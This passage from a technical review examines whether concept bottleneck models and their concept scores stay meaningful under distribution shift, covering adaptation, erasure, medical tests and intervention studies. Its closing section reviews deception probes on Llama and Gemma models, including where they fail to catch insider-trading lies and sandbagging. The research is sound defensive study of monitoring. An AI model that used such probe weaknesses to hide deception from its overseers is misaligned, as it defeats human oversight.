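Re-estimating batch statistics fits the normalization to the new data, whereas the alignment step keeps the old statistics and turns the concept directions until the new scores match them. This makes sense for noise, but it can damage a concept when the content of the images has changed. The stored statistics for "waterbird" include low scores for land. If the new waterbirds stand on land, matching those low scores favours a "land" direction that no longer responds to land. When Choi and colleagues used this step alone on Waterbirds, with a weak penalty on moving the directions, accuracy on the worse of the two classes fell almost to zero. Retraining the final layer accounted for most of the improvement on Waterbirds and Metashift,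 while alignment mattered most on corrupted images.

The table below shows how accuracy on the shifted test sets changed with all three steps. The last column is for a bottleneck whose concepts came from the language model GPT-3.

| Test set | Zero-shot classifier | Concept bank | Learned concepts | Concepts from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.7% | 82.6% → 84.4% | 89.8% → 85.1% | 81.2% → 84.6% |
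| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 32.0% → 60.7% | 45.0% → 61.1% | 46.2% → 62.7% |
| Metashift | 94.7% | 84.5% → 93.7% | 90.5% → 93.8% | 83.7% → 93.9% |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 89.7% → 91.2% | 95.0% → 92.5% | 91.8% → 93.2% |

On Waterbirds and Metashift, all three adapted bottlenecks ended within two points of the zero-shot classifier, and they seem to have learned its answers, including its mistakes. This also explains the losses in the learned-concept column, because that bottleneck was already better than the predictors that supplied its pseudo-labels, and copying them made it worse. In a harder test, Choi and colleagues added strong noise to Metashift images, and the first two steps lowered the concept-bank bottleneck's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%.

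With true labels in place of pseudo-labels, CONDA reached 95.4% on Waterbirds. This figure is hard to interpret because CONDA adapts to each batch before predicting it, so the model had already seen the true labels for the images it was tested on. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CONDA with true labels reached 97.3%, although the original model reached only 66.0% on clean ones.

### What "land" means after adaptation

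The weights in the final layer serve as the model's explanation, and adaptation changed them. Before adaptation, land concepts counted only towards "landbird", but afterwards they began to count towards "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this change as a success, comparable to a person correcting the model.

The new explanation accurately describes the adapted model, because the final layer adds up weighted concept scores and a positive weight on "land" raises the score for "waterbird". But it is as spurious a rule about birds as the old one. It works because every waterbird in the test set is on land, and it would fail on a duck in a lake. A person who knew about birds would set the background's weight to zero instead of reversing it.

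*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests roughly that correction by setting the misleading concepts to zero at test time on several versions of Metashift. In one version, beds appear with cats in training and with dogs in the test. With those concepts removed, the result still depended on how the model combined the rest. The paper's new model averaged 83.1% over six shifts, and a bottleneck with a linear final layer averaged 78.1%.

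CONDA's third step looks more promising, because three of its five new directions on Waterbirds were named "feathers", "wings" and "beak", the bird concepts that the original bank lacked. However, an automatic procedure chose the names by comparing each direction's scores across the test images with CLIP's scores for candidate captions. Every image contains a bird, and nearly every bird has feathers, wings and a beak, so the names don't show which feature of a bird each direction uses to tell the two classes apart.

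### Erasing the effect of a change in style

CONDA adapts a bottleneck using test images, whereas *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to prepare it for new kinds of image during training. A model trained on photographs may link "apple" to a red colour, a waxy surface and a round shape, but a pencil sketch shows only the shape.

Their method predicts the change from text alone. CLIP's text encoder E turns captions into vectors, and the difference

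Δt = E("A sketch of an apple") − E("A photo of an apple")

approximates the change from photographs to sketches. Multiplying the concept directions by this difference gives CΔt, the expected change in each concept score. Training then adds a penalty proportional to the average size of WCΔt, the resulting change in the class scores. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 200 kinds of image and averaged the penalty over all of them.

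They tested three kinds of bottleneck, all trained on photographs, on four new kinds of image. The penalty raised accuracy in all twelve cases, by 3.5 points on average, without lowering it on photographs. These are the results for the bottleneck whose concepts came from a language model:

| Test images | Linear classifier | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings of birds | 61.4% | 56.2% | 59.6% |
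| Clip art of animals | 86.8% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Sculptures of animals | 74.4% | 74.6% | 80.0% |
| 3D models of vehicles | 63.8% | 63.2% | 68.0% |

Across all three kinds of bottleneck, the ordinary versions did worse than the linear classifier in nine of the twelve cases. The versions with the penalty did better than the linear classifier in six. Concepts alone therefore gave no general protection against a change of style, but adding the penalty roughly closed the gap. The linear classifier didn't have the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that the concepts account for the improved bottlenecks' accuracy.

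Zeng and colleagues call their method concept erasing, but it leaves the concept scores unchanged. A sketch still gets a low score for "red", and the penalty only discourages this change in score from affecting the prediction. "Red" can still have weight when the penalty is zero. If its score falls by 0.4 in a sketch and the score for "clear outline" rises by 0.4, the two changes cancel out when the concepts have equal weights. In the examples that Zeng and colleagues show, style-dependent concepts did become less prominent among those with the largest weights.

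They also tried asking the language model for only those concepts that hold across all styles, which helped only in some cases. They suggest that even shared concepts look different in each style. A cartoon deer, for example, has exaggerated antlers.

### Medical images from different hospitals

Equipment and patients differ between hospitals, which gives a bottleneck another shortcut. To prevent a model from using this shortcut, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) built bottlenecks from medical literature in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. A language model reads articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and writes 150 questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Each question has its own classifier, trained on a separate collection of images with reports or captions. A final linear layer combines the answers, with a penalty if a concept's weight has the opposite sign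 from the one a language model predicts.

The shifted tests are deliberately extreme. In one, the training X-rays for each label all come from a single public collection, and the test set swaps the two collections. Another does the same with skin images from hospitals in Barcelona and Vienna. Other tests link the label to the patient's sex, age, race or body position. All the tasks have two classes, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

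| Model | X-rays, collection swapped | Skin images, hospital swapped | Average, five X-ray tests | Average, five skin tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 99.9% → 0.1% | 99.2% → 10.0% | 96.7% → 17.0% | 95.6% → 47.6% |
| Same concepts plus a bypass | 99.6% → 8.2% | 100% → 26.8% | 95.2% → 30.6% | 92.2% → 52.0% |
| Trained on the concept data, no bottleneck | 95.0% → 31.8% | 99.6% → 27.9% | 86.9% → 55.1% | 88.9% → 59.1% |
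| Bottleneck from medical literature | 91.6% → 52.3% | 88.2% → 77.5% | 89.7% → 58.8% | 86.0% → 70.5% |

The standard transformer learned to recognise each image's source almost perfectly, so swapping the sources made nearly all its answers wrong. The bottleneck model's accuracy fell much less, probably in part because its concept classifiers learned from other images, which lacked the artificial link between source and label.

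The second row is the clearest evidence for a strict bottleneck. That model used the same concepts but let other information bypass them, and it lost almost all the benefit. But the network in the third row, which learned from the same concept data without a concept layer, came within four points of the bottleneck on average on X-rays. Much of the gain on X-rays may therefore come from the extra medical training data. On skin images, the bottleneck itself seems to matter more.

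The bottleneck's 52.3% in the X-ray test is also no better than guessing, so although it wasn't systematically wrong, it could no longer diagnose. On datasets without an artificial link, the bottleneck scored 73.1% on X-rays and the transformer scored 70.2%. On skin images, the bottleneck scored 78.1% and the transformer 84.3%.

A swap of this kind is much harsher than moving a model to a new hospital. Camelyon17 is closer to a hospital move, and the bottlenecks tested on it lost little or nothing. But in Corbetta and colleagues' eye-disease test, a post-hoc bottleneck lost most of its advantage over guessing. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He et al., 2025) attributes such failures to some useful concepts responding too weakly to the new images and some confusing ones responding when they should not. Its method amplifies the useful concepts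 and masks the confusing ones.

### Language models with concept layers

Developers have begun to build concept layers into language models too. The largest example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator to label passages with them. The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts and an unnamed remainder.

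The model was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Its average benchmark score was within roughly 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Larger versions predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through those concepts.

The exact sum holds for any text because it follows from the design of the layer. It shows how much a concept contributed to a word, but not whether the concept's name fits the passage. For an unfamiliar dialect or a new kind of document, the contributions would still add up even if the names were wrong. An accuracy test that used the annotator's labels might not reveal these errors, because the model learned the concepts from the same annotator and could repeat its mistakes.

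A search in December 2026 found no test of whether the concepts in Steerling-8B or a similar language model keep their meaning on shifted text, though a single search could have missed one. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds concept layers to existing language models and reports that they preserve performance and agreement with the original model, but these results don't show whether the concepts keep their meaning under shift. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) covers bottlenecks for news articles and restaurant reviews, but its dataset for distribution shift is TravelingBirds, which consists of images.

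### When accuracy and meaning come apart

A concept bottleneck model can predict the right label from wrong concepts. Suppose it predicts "waterbird" whenever at least two of three concepts are present: webbed feet, a flat bill and water. For a duck on grass, the correct concepts are webbed feet and a flat bill. If the model misses the feet but wrongly detects water, it still counts two concepts and gives the right label, even though two of its three concept predictions are wrong.

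On Waterbirds, by contrast, the concept scores can be right while the final layer's rule is wrong. When a duck stands on grass, the model may correctly score "land" high and "water" low. The final layer then predicts "landbird" because land backgrounds went with landbirds in training. The 32.0% accuracy could therefore occur even if the concept scores kept their meaning. Choi and colleagues report no concept accuracy for this test, so wrong scores could also have contributed.

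High accuracy after a shift rules out some failures. If a model with a strict bottleneck still classifies 200 species well, its concept scores must contain a good deal of information about the species. That information may not match the concepts the scores are named after, and leakage makes such a mismatch more likely.

Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on a concept model's label error in a new domain, but a low bound doesn't guarantee that the model's concepts are right there either. The bound is the sum of four terms: the label error in the training domain when the model is given the true concepts, half a measure of the distance between the domains, the error of the best classifier for both domains, and a multiple of the concept error in the training domain. None of these terms measures concept error in the new domain.

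*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the concepts a model lists for an image before and after corruption. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either. If each list has five concepts and they share three, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. On CIFAR-100 images, the similarity fell rapidly with stronger corruption for an ordinary bottleneck model built without concept labels. It stayed above 0.7 even at the highest strength for the new model, which represents concepts in a curved space. High similarity doesn't show that the concepts are correct, because a model that listed the same five concepts for every image would score 1.

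In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to alter pictures of birds, either by adding noise to the generator's input or by reversing chosen concepts. The concept bottleneck model changed its label more often than a standard network at every strength of alteration they tried, but only the difference with five concepts reversed was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The change in the bottleneck model's concept scores predicted how often its label changed better than the number of concepts changed in the picture, which was a poor predictor. On a second dataset with broader classes, neither model's labels changed much.

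Checking whether the concept scores are still right on shifted images requires concept labels for those images. Koh and colleagues had such labels for TravelingBirds, because pasting a bird onto a new background doesn't change its wings. But every bird of a species has the same labels, so a network could recognise a crow by its beak and predict black wings without using any information from the wings. Its concept error would be low until it was tested on a crow with white wings.

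## Tests of whether a concept score still tracks its concept

Testing a model on a picture of a crow with white wings would show whether the model detects wing colour or recalls it from the species. Photographs of such birds are rare, so in *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of birds with one attribute replaced.

### Birds with the wrong crown

The dataset has 38,400 images of 33 species. One example is a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. An image generator given that caption usually draws an ordinary Blue Jay, so Bader and colleagues use two captions, one for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one for any bird with a yellow crown. Their generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a caption. They run it once with each caption, starting from the same noise. In the early steps they average the two runs' noise estimates wherever these are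 similar, which helps the yellow crown appear on the jay. They then let the two images develop separately and discard the one of the other bird.

They made 500 images for each pairing of species and attribute. A model that answers questions about pictures rejected those without the new attribute, and they kept the 50 it was most confident about. People then checked samples, and 768 pairings remained. In a separate test, volunteers had to say which attribute each bird had and picked the new one 94.0% of the time.

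Concept models did much worse. The table shows how often each model labeled concepts correctly on ordinary photographs, how often it detected the new attribute, and how often it still predicted the old attribute that was no longer present. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score.

| Model | Labels right, ordinary photographs | New attribute detected | Removed attribute reported |
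|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 96.7% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 96.9% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Independent, labels for each photograph | 85.3% | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint, labels for each photograph | 86.0% | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Separate network for each concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CEM | 81.3% | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 3.2% |

The best detection rate was 45.7%, which Bader and colleagues note is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The rate at which a model reports the removed attribute is a better comparison than a coin toss, because a model can reach 100% detection by reporting every attribute as present. The independent bottleneck reported the removed attribute more often than the new one, so its answers were no better than uninformative. CEM reported the new attribute far more often than the removed one, so its scores did follow the change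 to some extent.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reveal this. On those photographs, the two most accurate models agreed with the labels almost 97% of the time, while CEM, which did best on the altered birds, agreed only 81.3% of the time. One reason is that the labels describe species rather than individual birds. People who labelled individual photographs agreed with the species lists 82.5% of the time across all attributes, but only 57.5% of the time when a list said that an attribute was present. A model that agrees 96.7% of the time matches the lists better than people who looked at the birds, and the easiest way to do that is to recognise the species. Training on labels for each photograph removes this incentive, but it didn't improve detection.

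The 79.4% accuracy for separate networks is also misleading because these networks hardly ever predicted that an attribute was present, which by itself gives an accuracy of about 80%.

Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer attributes from the species they recognise. That fits the results on ordinary photographs but doesn't fully explain those on altered ones. A model that reproduced the Blue Jay's attribute list would predict a blue crown nearly every time and a yellow crown almost never. The independent bottleneck predicted blue 48.4% of the time and yellow 40.8%, which looks more like confusion. The altered bird may resemble several species, so that the model mixes their lists. Or generating the images may introduce a separate shift that disrupts the scores whatever the bird looks like. Testing the model on generated Blue Jays with nothing replaced would separate the two explanations.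 If it predicted a blue crown on nearly all of them, the new crown would be responsible for the confusion.

Two findings suggest that image generation isn't the whole problem. Bader and colleagues chose the 33 species because a classifier trained on bird photographs correctly identified all 20 unaltered generated images of each, so at least one network could recognise generated birds. They also asked CLIP and similar foundation models to choose one attribute from each group, such as one crown colour. The best model identified the new attribute in 46.8% of images, compared with 92.4% for people. The models chose the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of images, where guessing would give 9.3%. Poor image quality alone would not explain why they chose the species' usual attribute more often than chance.

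### Changes outside the concept's region

A score should follow its concept, and it should also stay put when something else in the picture changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) defines three measures of whether it does. Each one alters the image outside the region where the concept appears:

- Locality leakage uses adversarial changes, which an algorithm designs to move the score.
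- Locality intervention uses changes that keep the image in-distribution.
- Locality masking hides parts of the image, which makes it out-of-distribution.

If the score for "red fruit" changes while the fruit stays the same, the model must be using something other than the fruit. However, the measures differ in how relevant they are to ordinary use. High locality leakage shows that some harmful change exists, but a different camera or a change in weather might never produce it. Masking might change a score because the model has never seen a large blank patch, even if it normally ignores what the patch covers. In-distribution changes are closer to the new backgrounds in TravelingBirds.

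A model could pass all three tests and still fail on SUB if its "yellow crown" score depended only on the texture of the crown's feathers rather than their colour. Some dependence on the surroundings is also reasonable, because the light in the rest of a photograph helps to distinguish a white wing in shadow from a grey one.

### Shape and colour in new scenes

A shift can affect concepts in the same model differently. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) trained a network that divides a scene into objects and predicts each object's shape, colour, size and material. They moved it between CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with plain solids, and CLEVR-Tex, which has textured surfaces, and trained the whole network further on the new scenes.

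When the network was moved from plain to textured scenes, accuracy was 91% for shape and 98.5% for size, but only 22% for colour. In the opposite direction, accuracy was about 90% for every concept. Tiwari and colleagues infer that a network needs varied surfaces in its original training data to learn a robust concept of colour.

A shortage of labels could also explain the low colour accuracy. When the network was trained on CLEVR alone, its colour accuracy was 21.8% with labels for 1% of the images and 91.4% with labels for all of them. With 1% labelled, it already reached 71.4% on shape and 88.1% on size. If the network had few labels for the textured scenes, it might have done just as badly on colour without any change of domain.

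They also moved networks between flat and three-dimensional drawings. With one pair of datasets, a network trained on flat shapes failed on solid ones at first, but reached about 99% accuracy for shape after further training. With another pair, the network adapted from flat to solid objects but failed in the other direction, where the shading it relied on was missing. The successes show that a network can relearn a concept for new images, but not that the original score kept its meaning, because further training changed the network that produced it.

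In one of their experiments, they trained a network to diagnose skin lesions from one collection and, without further training, tested whether it could tell malignant from benign lesions in another. With labels for 1% of the training images, accuracy was 65.7% on the original collection and 74.7% on the new one. With labels for 75%, accuracy was 89.7% on the original collection and 66.2% on the new one. The extra labels improved accuracy on the original collection but seem to have made the diagnosis more specific to it. The rise from 65.7% to 74.7% is odd and may only reflect a different mix of lesions in the new collection.

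### Corrections that no longer work

When concept scores are wrong, a person can correct them. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested whether these corrections, called concept interventions, help on shifted images. They found that this depends on what information besides the concept scores the model uses to make its final prediction.

Many newer models predict the label from extra information as well as the concepts, because a list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters for the prediction. The extra information helps on familiar images. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models with only a quarter of the usual bird attributes, a plain bottleneck identified 56.5% of birds correctly, while CEM, which uses extra information, identified 74.4%. On shifted images, however, the extra information can be out-of-distribution,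 and they use the term "leakage poisoning" for the errors that remain because correcting the concepts doesn't remove it.

For example, suppose a model predicts "crow" when 2c + r is greater than 1, where c is 1 if the bird has black wings and 0 otherwise, and r is the extra information. On familiar images, r stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so it adjusts the total only slightly. If noise in the photograph pushes r to −3, the total is still only −1 after a person sets c to 1, so the model doesn't predict "crow" even though its only concept is now correct. A plain bottleneck has no r, so the same correction gives a total of 2, however noisy the photograph is.

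Their main test set up to 10% of the colour values in each image to the minimum or maximum. These are the accuracies with no corrections on familiar images, and with every concept corrected on both kinds:

| Images and model | Familiar, no corrections | Familiar, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, plain bottleneck | 71.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Birds, post-hoc bottleneck with extra path | 71.8% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
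| CIFAR-10, plain bottleneck | 77.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CEM | 80.1% | 90.6% | 75.3% |

In both pairs, the model with an extra path was slightly better on familiar images before any corrections but never recovered on noisy ones. With every concept corrected, the plain bottleneck gave the same result for clean and noisy photographs because its final layer received the same input in both cases.

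The plain bottleneck identified only 14.4% of the noisy birds before any corrections, so its own concept scores may not have survived the shift. Its accuracy rose to 77.6% when a person corrected 40% of the concept groups, and to 91.9% when they corrected 60%. Of the four things that might survive a shift, the model's use of its concepts survived here, but its task accuracy did not.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard, which they call bounded intervenability. For any test distribution and any set S of corrected concepts, it requires

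accuracy after correcting S ≥ average of P(y | c_S)

The right-hand side is the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the corrected concept values c_S and not the image. For example, if black wings and a cone-shaped bill are enough to identify the right species 30% of the time, a model given both facts should be right at least 30% of the time, however poor the photograph. A model that falls below this limit would be more accurate if it ignored the image. In practice, they estimated the limit with a small network trained only on concept values, some of them hidden at random.

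### Limiting the extra path

Their own model, MixCEM, tries to keep the extra information on familiar images and reduce it on unfamiliar ones. For each concept it learns two fixed lists of numbers, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. It adjusts each fixed list c̄ with a list r(x) computed from the image:

c(x) = c̄ + (1 − H(p)) r(x), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

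Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty from 0 to 1. At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1, so the model keeps none of the extra information. It keeps 53% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. A correction selects the "present" or "absent" list, but the factor 1 − H(p) still uses the model's original p. Training also makes MixCEM predict labels from the fixed lists alone and sometimes drops r(x) at random, so the final layer learns to predict labels without the extra information.

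The method is based on the observation that CEM's concept predictions were more uncertain for noisy images of birds than for clean ones. It worked well in most tests. On a set of animal photographs with only 10% of the usual concepts, MixCEM reached 98.0% accuracy on familiar images and 83.7% on noisy ones when every concept was corrected. On the noisy images it was up to 48 points ahead of CEM. Before corrections, it was slightly less accurate than CEM on familiar images (88.7% compared with 90.1%). Blurred, rotated and low-resolution images gave similar results. MixCEM also met the minimum standard except on CIFAR-10 and, briefly, a set of faces, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame unreliable concept labels.

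A harder test changed the domain from handwritten digits in training to photographs of house numbers at test time. Each example contained 11 digits, and the model had to predict whether their sum was more than a quarter of the maximum. Only five of the digits were available as concepts. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points higher than CEM's. It was about 7 points higher than that of IntCEM, a version of CEM that receives corrections during training, and about 3 points higher than that of ProbCBM, which represents concepts by probability distributions. The 31-point lead overstates the effect of the shift, because CEM was hard to train on this task.

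MixCEM's advantage on TravelingBirds depended on how complete the concept list was. With only a quarter of the attributes, MixCEM was more accurate than its rivals on the shuffled backgrounds, both before and after concept corrections. With the full list, plain bottlenecks and ProbCBM were more accurate than MixCEM before corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed concept values keep a model from using the background as a shortcut.

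MixCEM's main weakness is that a shift can make a model wrong without making it uncertain. If the model gives a yellow-crowned jay a 99% probability of having a blue crown, it still uses 92% of the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reduce overconfidence by adjusting the probabilities using held-out familiar images, but this can't guarantee that the probabilities will be right on shifted images. A person also can't correct a concept that the shift has made unrecognisable, such as a bone spur in a badly blurred x-ray.

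*GlanceNets* (2022) treats leakage more strictly, as a problem of detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The model divides its internal description of an image into named concepts, which it uses for the prediction, and unnamed factors, which it uses only to reconstruct the image. It also learns a typical set of concept values for each class. If the reconstruction is poor, or the concept values are too far from those of every class, the model treats the input as unfamiliar. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) explains that the model then makes no prediction, so nothing can leak into one. It also notes that GlanceNets need a moderate number of concept labels, and that how to obtain them is still an open problem.

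Refusing to predict may be sensible for an occasional strange x-ray, but after a hospital replaces its scanner, the model might refuse most x-rays. Corrections would not help, because there is no prediction to update. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left GlanceNets out of their comparison for this reason. The method could also miss some shifts because it looks for inputs that fit none of the known classes. A Blue Jay with a yellow crown might still be close enough to other Blue Jays to be accepted.

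### Concepts that cannot describe the new input

Plain bottlenecks recover under noise because the correct concept values still describe the image. Under some other shifts, they don't. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of two types of robot that differ in their body parts. The robots had ten foot shapes, five pointed and five flat, but only six appeared in the training data. One model had a separate concept for each of those six. In the test set, 40% of robots had one of the other four shapes. For these robots, the correct value of all six foot concepts was "absent", which didn't indicate whether the feet were pointed or flat.

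With every concept corrected, this model was correct for 77% of the robots with new feet and 92% of the others. A second model, which had one broad concept for pointed or flat feet, scored 91% and 93%, respectively. The broad concept still applied to shapes missing from the training data, but the narrow ones didn't cover them.

Letting extra information through did not solve the problem. CEM's internal lists contained the shape of the new feet, since a probe trained on robots with new feet could identify it with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on new ones. CEM's final layer had also learned from familiar feet, which may be why it made little use of the information.

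Skirzyński and colleagues also show that even a plain bottleneck can leak. Its concept scores are usually probabilities, and a final layer can learn to use the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 although both mean "present". Perfect corrections lowered the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on CLIP's concept labels from 71.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they replaced the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers, which didn't change which concepts it judged present. The corrections had therefore done harm mainly by erasing the extra information in the probabilities. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw a related failure in bottlenecks whose scores have no upper or lower limit. When the list of concepts was incomplete, those models became less accurate as people corrected more concepts.

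Real corrections also contain mistakes. On the robots with the broad foot concept, perfect corrections raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, but a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised it only to 86.0%. The plain bottleneck's recovery to 98.0% on noisy bird photographs also assumes perfect corrections, and a person looking at such photographs would probably make more errors than usual.

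### Concept scores as a warning

Since concept scores change when the inputs do, they can help to detect a shift and describe it. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, compare each concept's predictions on familiar images with its predictions on new ones. The new images need no labels. If a statistical test finds a significant difference for at least one concept, the method reports a shift. It then ranks the concepts by

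share of concept i = tᵢ / (t₁ + … + tₖ)

where tᵢ is the test statistic for concept i, which is larger when the two sets of predictions differ more. If the statistics for size, shape and position are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, size accounts for 75% of the total and goes to the top of the list.

The tests used drawings of simple shapes, with between 10 and 10,000 new images at a time. In one experiment, the network was trained to name the shape. Methods that monitor only the network's predictions worked well when some shapes became rarer. When the size or position of the shapes changed, a method that used the final labels never detected it, and one that used the label probabilities did so only in some cases, with large samples. Naming a shape doesn't require information about its size, so the network may discard it. Two methods that compress the images without reference to any task had the opposite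 weakness and missed the change in the mix of shapes.

The concept method detected both kinds of change and usually identified the right cause. It ranked size first when sizes had changed, the two position concepts first when the drawings had moved, and shape first when some shapes had been removed. It did this even though its predictions of the two position concepts were only 87% and 88% accurate on familiar drawings.

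But the ranking can mislead, because the shares always add up to 100%. If the change involves something not on the list, such as the lighting, one of the listed concepts will still rank first. The method also doesn't distinguish a change in the objects from a change in only their scores. A higher average for "large" could mean that the objects are larger, that the camera is closer, or that a new lens has caused prediction errors. And the method can't detect changes that don't affect the scores. If a model had learned to infer attributes from the species, a flock of yellow-crowned jays might hardly alter its average "yellow crown" score.

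Uncertainty can be measured on a single image, while comparing distributions requires many. Skirzyński and colleagues use uncertainty to decide when a person should check a concept. Their model is given pictures of completed Sudoku puzzles and predicts 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain the digits 1 to 9. If it is too uncertain about whether the whole solution is valid, it passes the board to a person. The target was 99% accuracy on the boards it decided itself.

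A plain bottleneck decided 79.8% of boards with clear images and 58.8% at a fifth of the resolution. Letting a person check up to three concepts on each uncertain board raised these figures to 84.0% and 70.6%. Each concept predictor was only a few percentage points less accurate at the lower resolution, but a valid board requires all 27 concepts to be right. The share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from about a quarter to more than half.

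The model was therefore more cautious when the images were harder to read. But its probabilities had been calibrated on held-out boards from the same generated data. If a new scanner made a faint 3 look like a clear 8, the model could be confidently wrong about a row and so not flag it for a person to check.

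## Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another

Researchers usually fit a probe on one labelled dataset. When they test it on another, they keep the first dataset's means and standard deviations for scaling the activations, along with any principal components, the direction and the threshold. By the algebra above, means that don't match the new dataset can ruin the threshold but don't affect how the probe ranks examples within that dataset. A direction that suits only the first dataset can ruin both the threshold and the ranking.

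### Deception probes trained on role-play

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data came from role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and after dropping the ambiguous ones, Yoo and Skapars had 172 deceptive and 59 honest replies. They averaged the activations over each reply, scaled them to zero mean and unit variance, and fitted a logistic regression.

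The probe was then applied to three other datasets, using the means and standard deviations from the role-play dataset. In two of them, the model plays a trader who has used inside information. For one dataset it writes a report about the trade, and for the other it answers a direct request to confirm that it used no inside information. In the third, called sandbagging, the model is instructed to underperform on some tasks. AUROC was 0.874 for the confirmations, 0.706 for the reports and 0.606 for sandbagging.

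Yoo and Skapars also trained probes directly on each target dataset, with the same role-play scaling and only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. These probes reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the scaling and the loss of information can't explain the two low scores. The 100 components contain enough information about deception in all three settings, but the role-play probe uses the wrong direction. This is unsurprising because a layer of this model has 4,096 activations and the training set has only 231 examples, so a great many directions separate the two classes perfectly. The role-play labels don't determine which of these would also work for a trader.

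Training on role-play data can still produce a better probe direction if the probe uses the right components. Yoo and Skapars started with no components and repeatedly added whichever of the 100 most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, while still fitting the probe's weights to role-play data alone. About 15 components were enough to produce a better direction.

| Components used by the role-play probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
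|---|---|---|
| No selection, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Selected from written descriptions, no target labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Selected with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row is an upper bound, because an operator who had target labels could train on them directly. Simpler rules for choosing components did worse. Probes using the components with the most variance scored much lower on both hard datasets, and probes using those with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than probes using all the activations. Choosing the components that mattered most to a target-trained probe worked for the reports but scored below chance for sandbagging. This may be because a component can separate lies from honest replies in both role-play and sandbagging but with opposite signs, so the weight learned from role-play has the wrong sign for sandbagging.

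The method in the middle row needs no target labels. For each component, Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 twice. One of these contrasted denial and deflection with giving details. The search with target labels had also chosen it for both hard datasets, along with a component that GPT-5-mini rated 3 and described as talk of illness and leave versus talk of projects. Either that description missed something about the component, or the contrast it describes happened to help on those datasets.

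The descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound for the reports and 25% for sandbagging. These results all come from one model, one layer and one source dataset, and Yoo and Skapars didn't re-estimate the scaling on the targets.

### One deception probe or several

Better training data might yield a better direction without selecting components. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied the training data systematically. They trained probes on plain factual statements that they inserted as the model's reply. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. The probes learned to distinguish the two cases from the activations, excluding those at the last five tokens, which would often reveal whether the statement was true.

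They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and each of the other three explained less than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

In their main test, Natarajan and colleagues used ten datasets of replies that Gemma wrote itself. AUROC averaged 0.689 with the standard instructions and 0.721 with the best single alternative, which they picked on a small validation set. The average rose to 0.797 when they chose a different probe for each dataset from a set that targeted deception types such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it.

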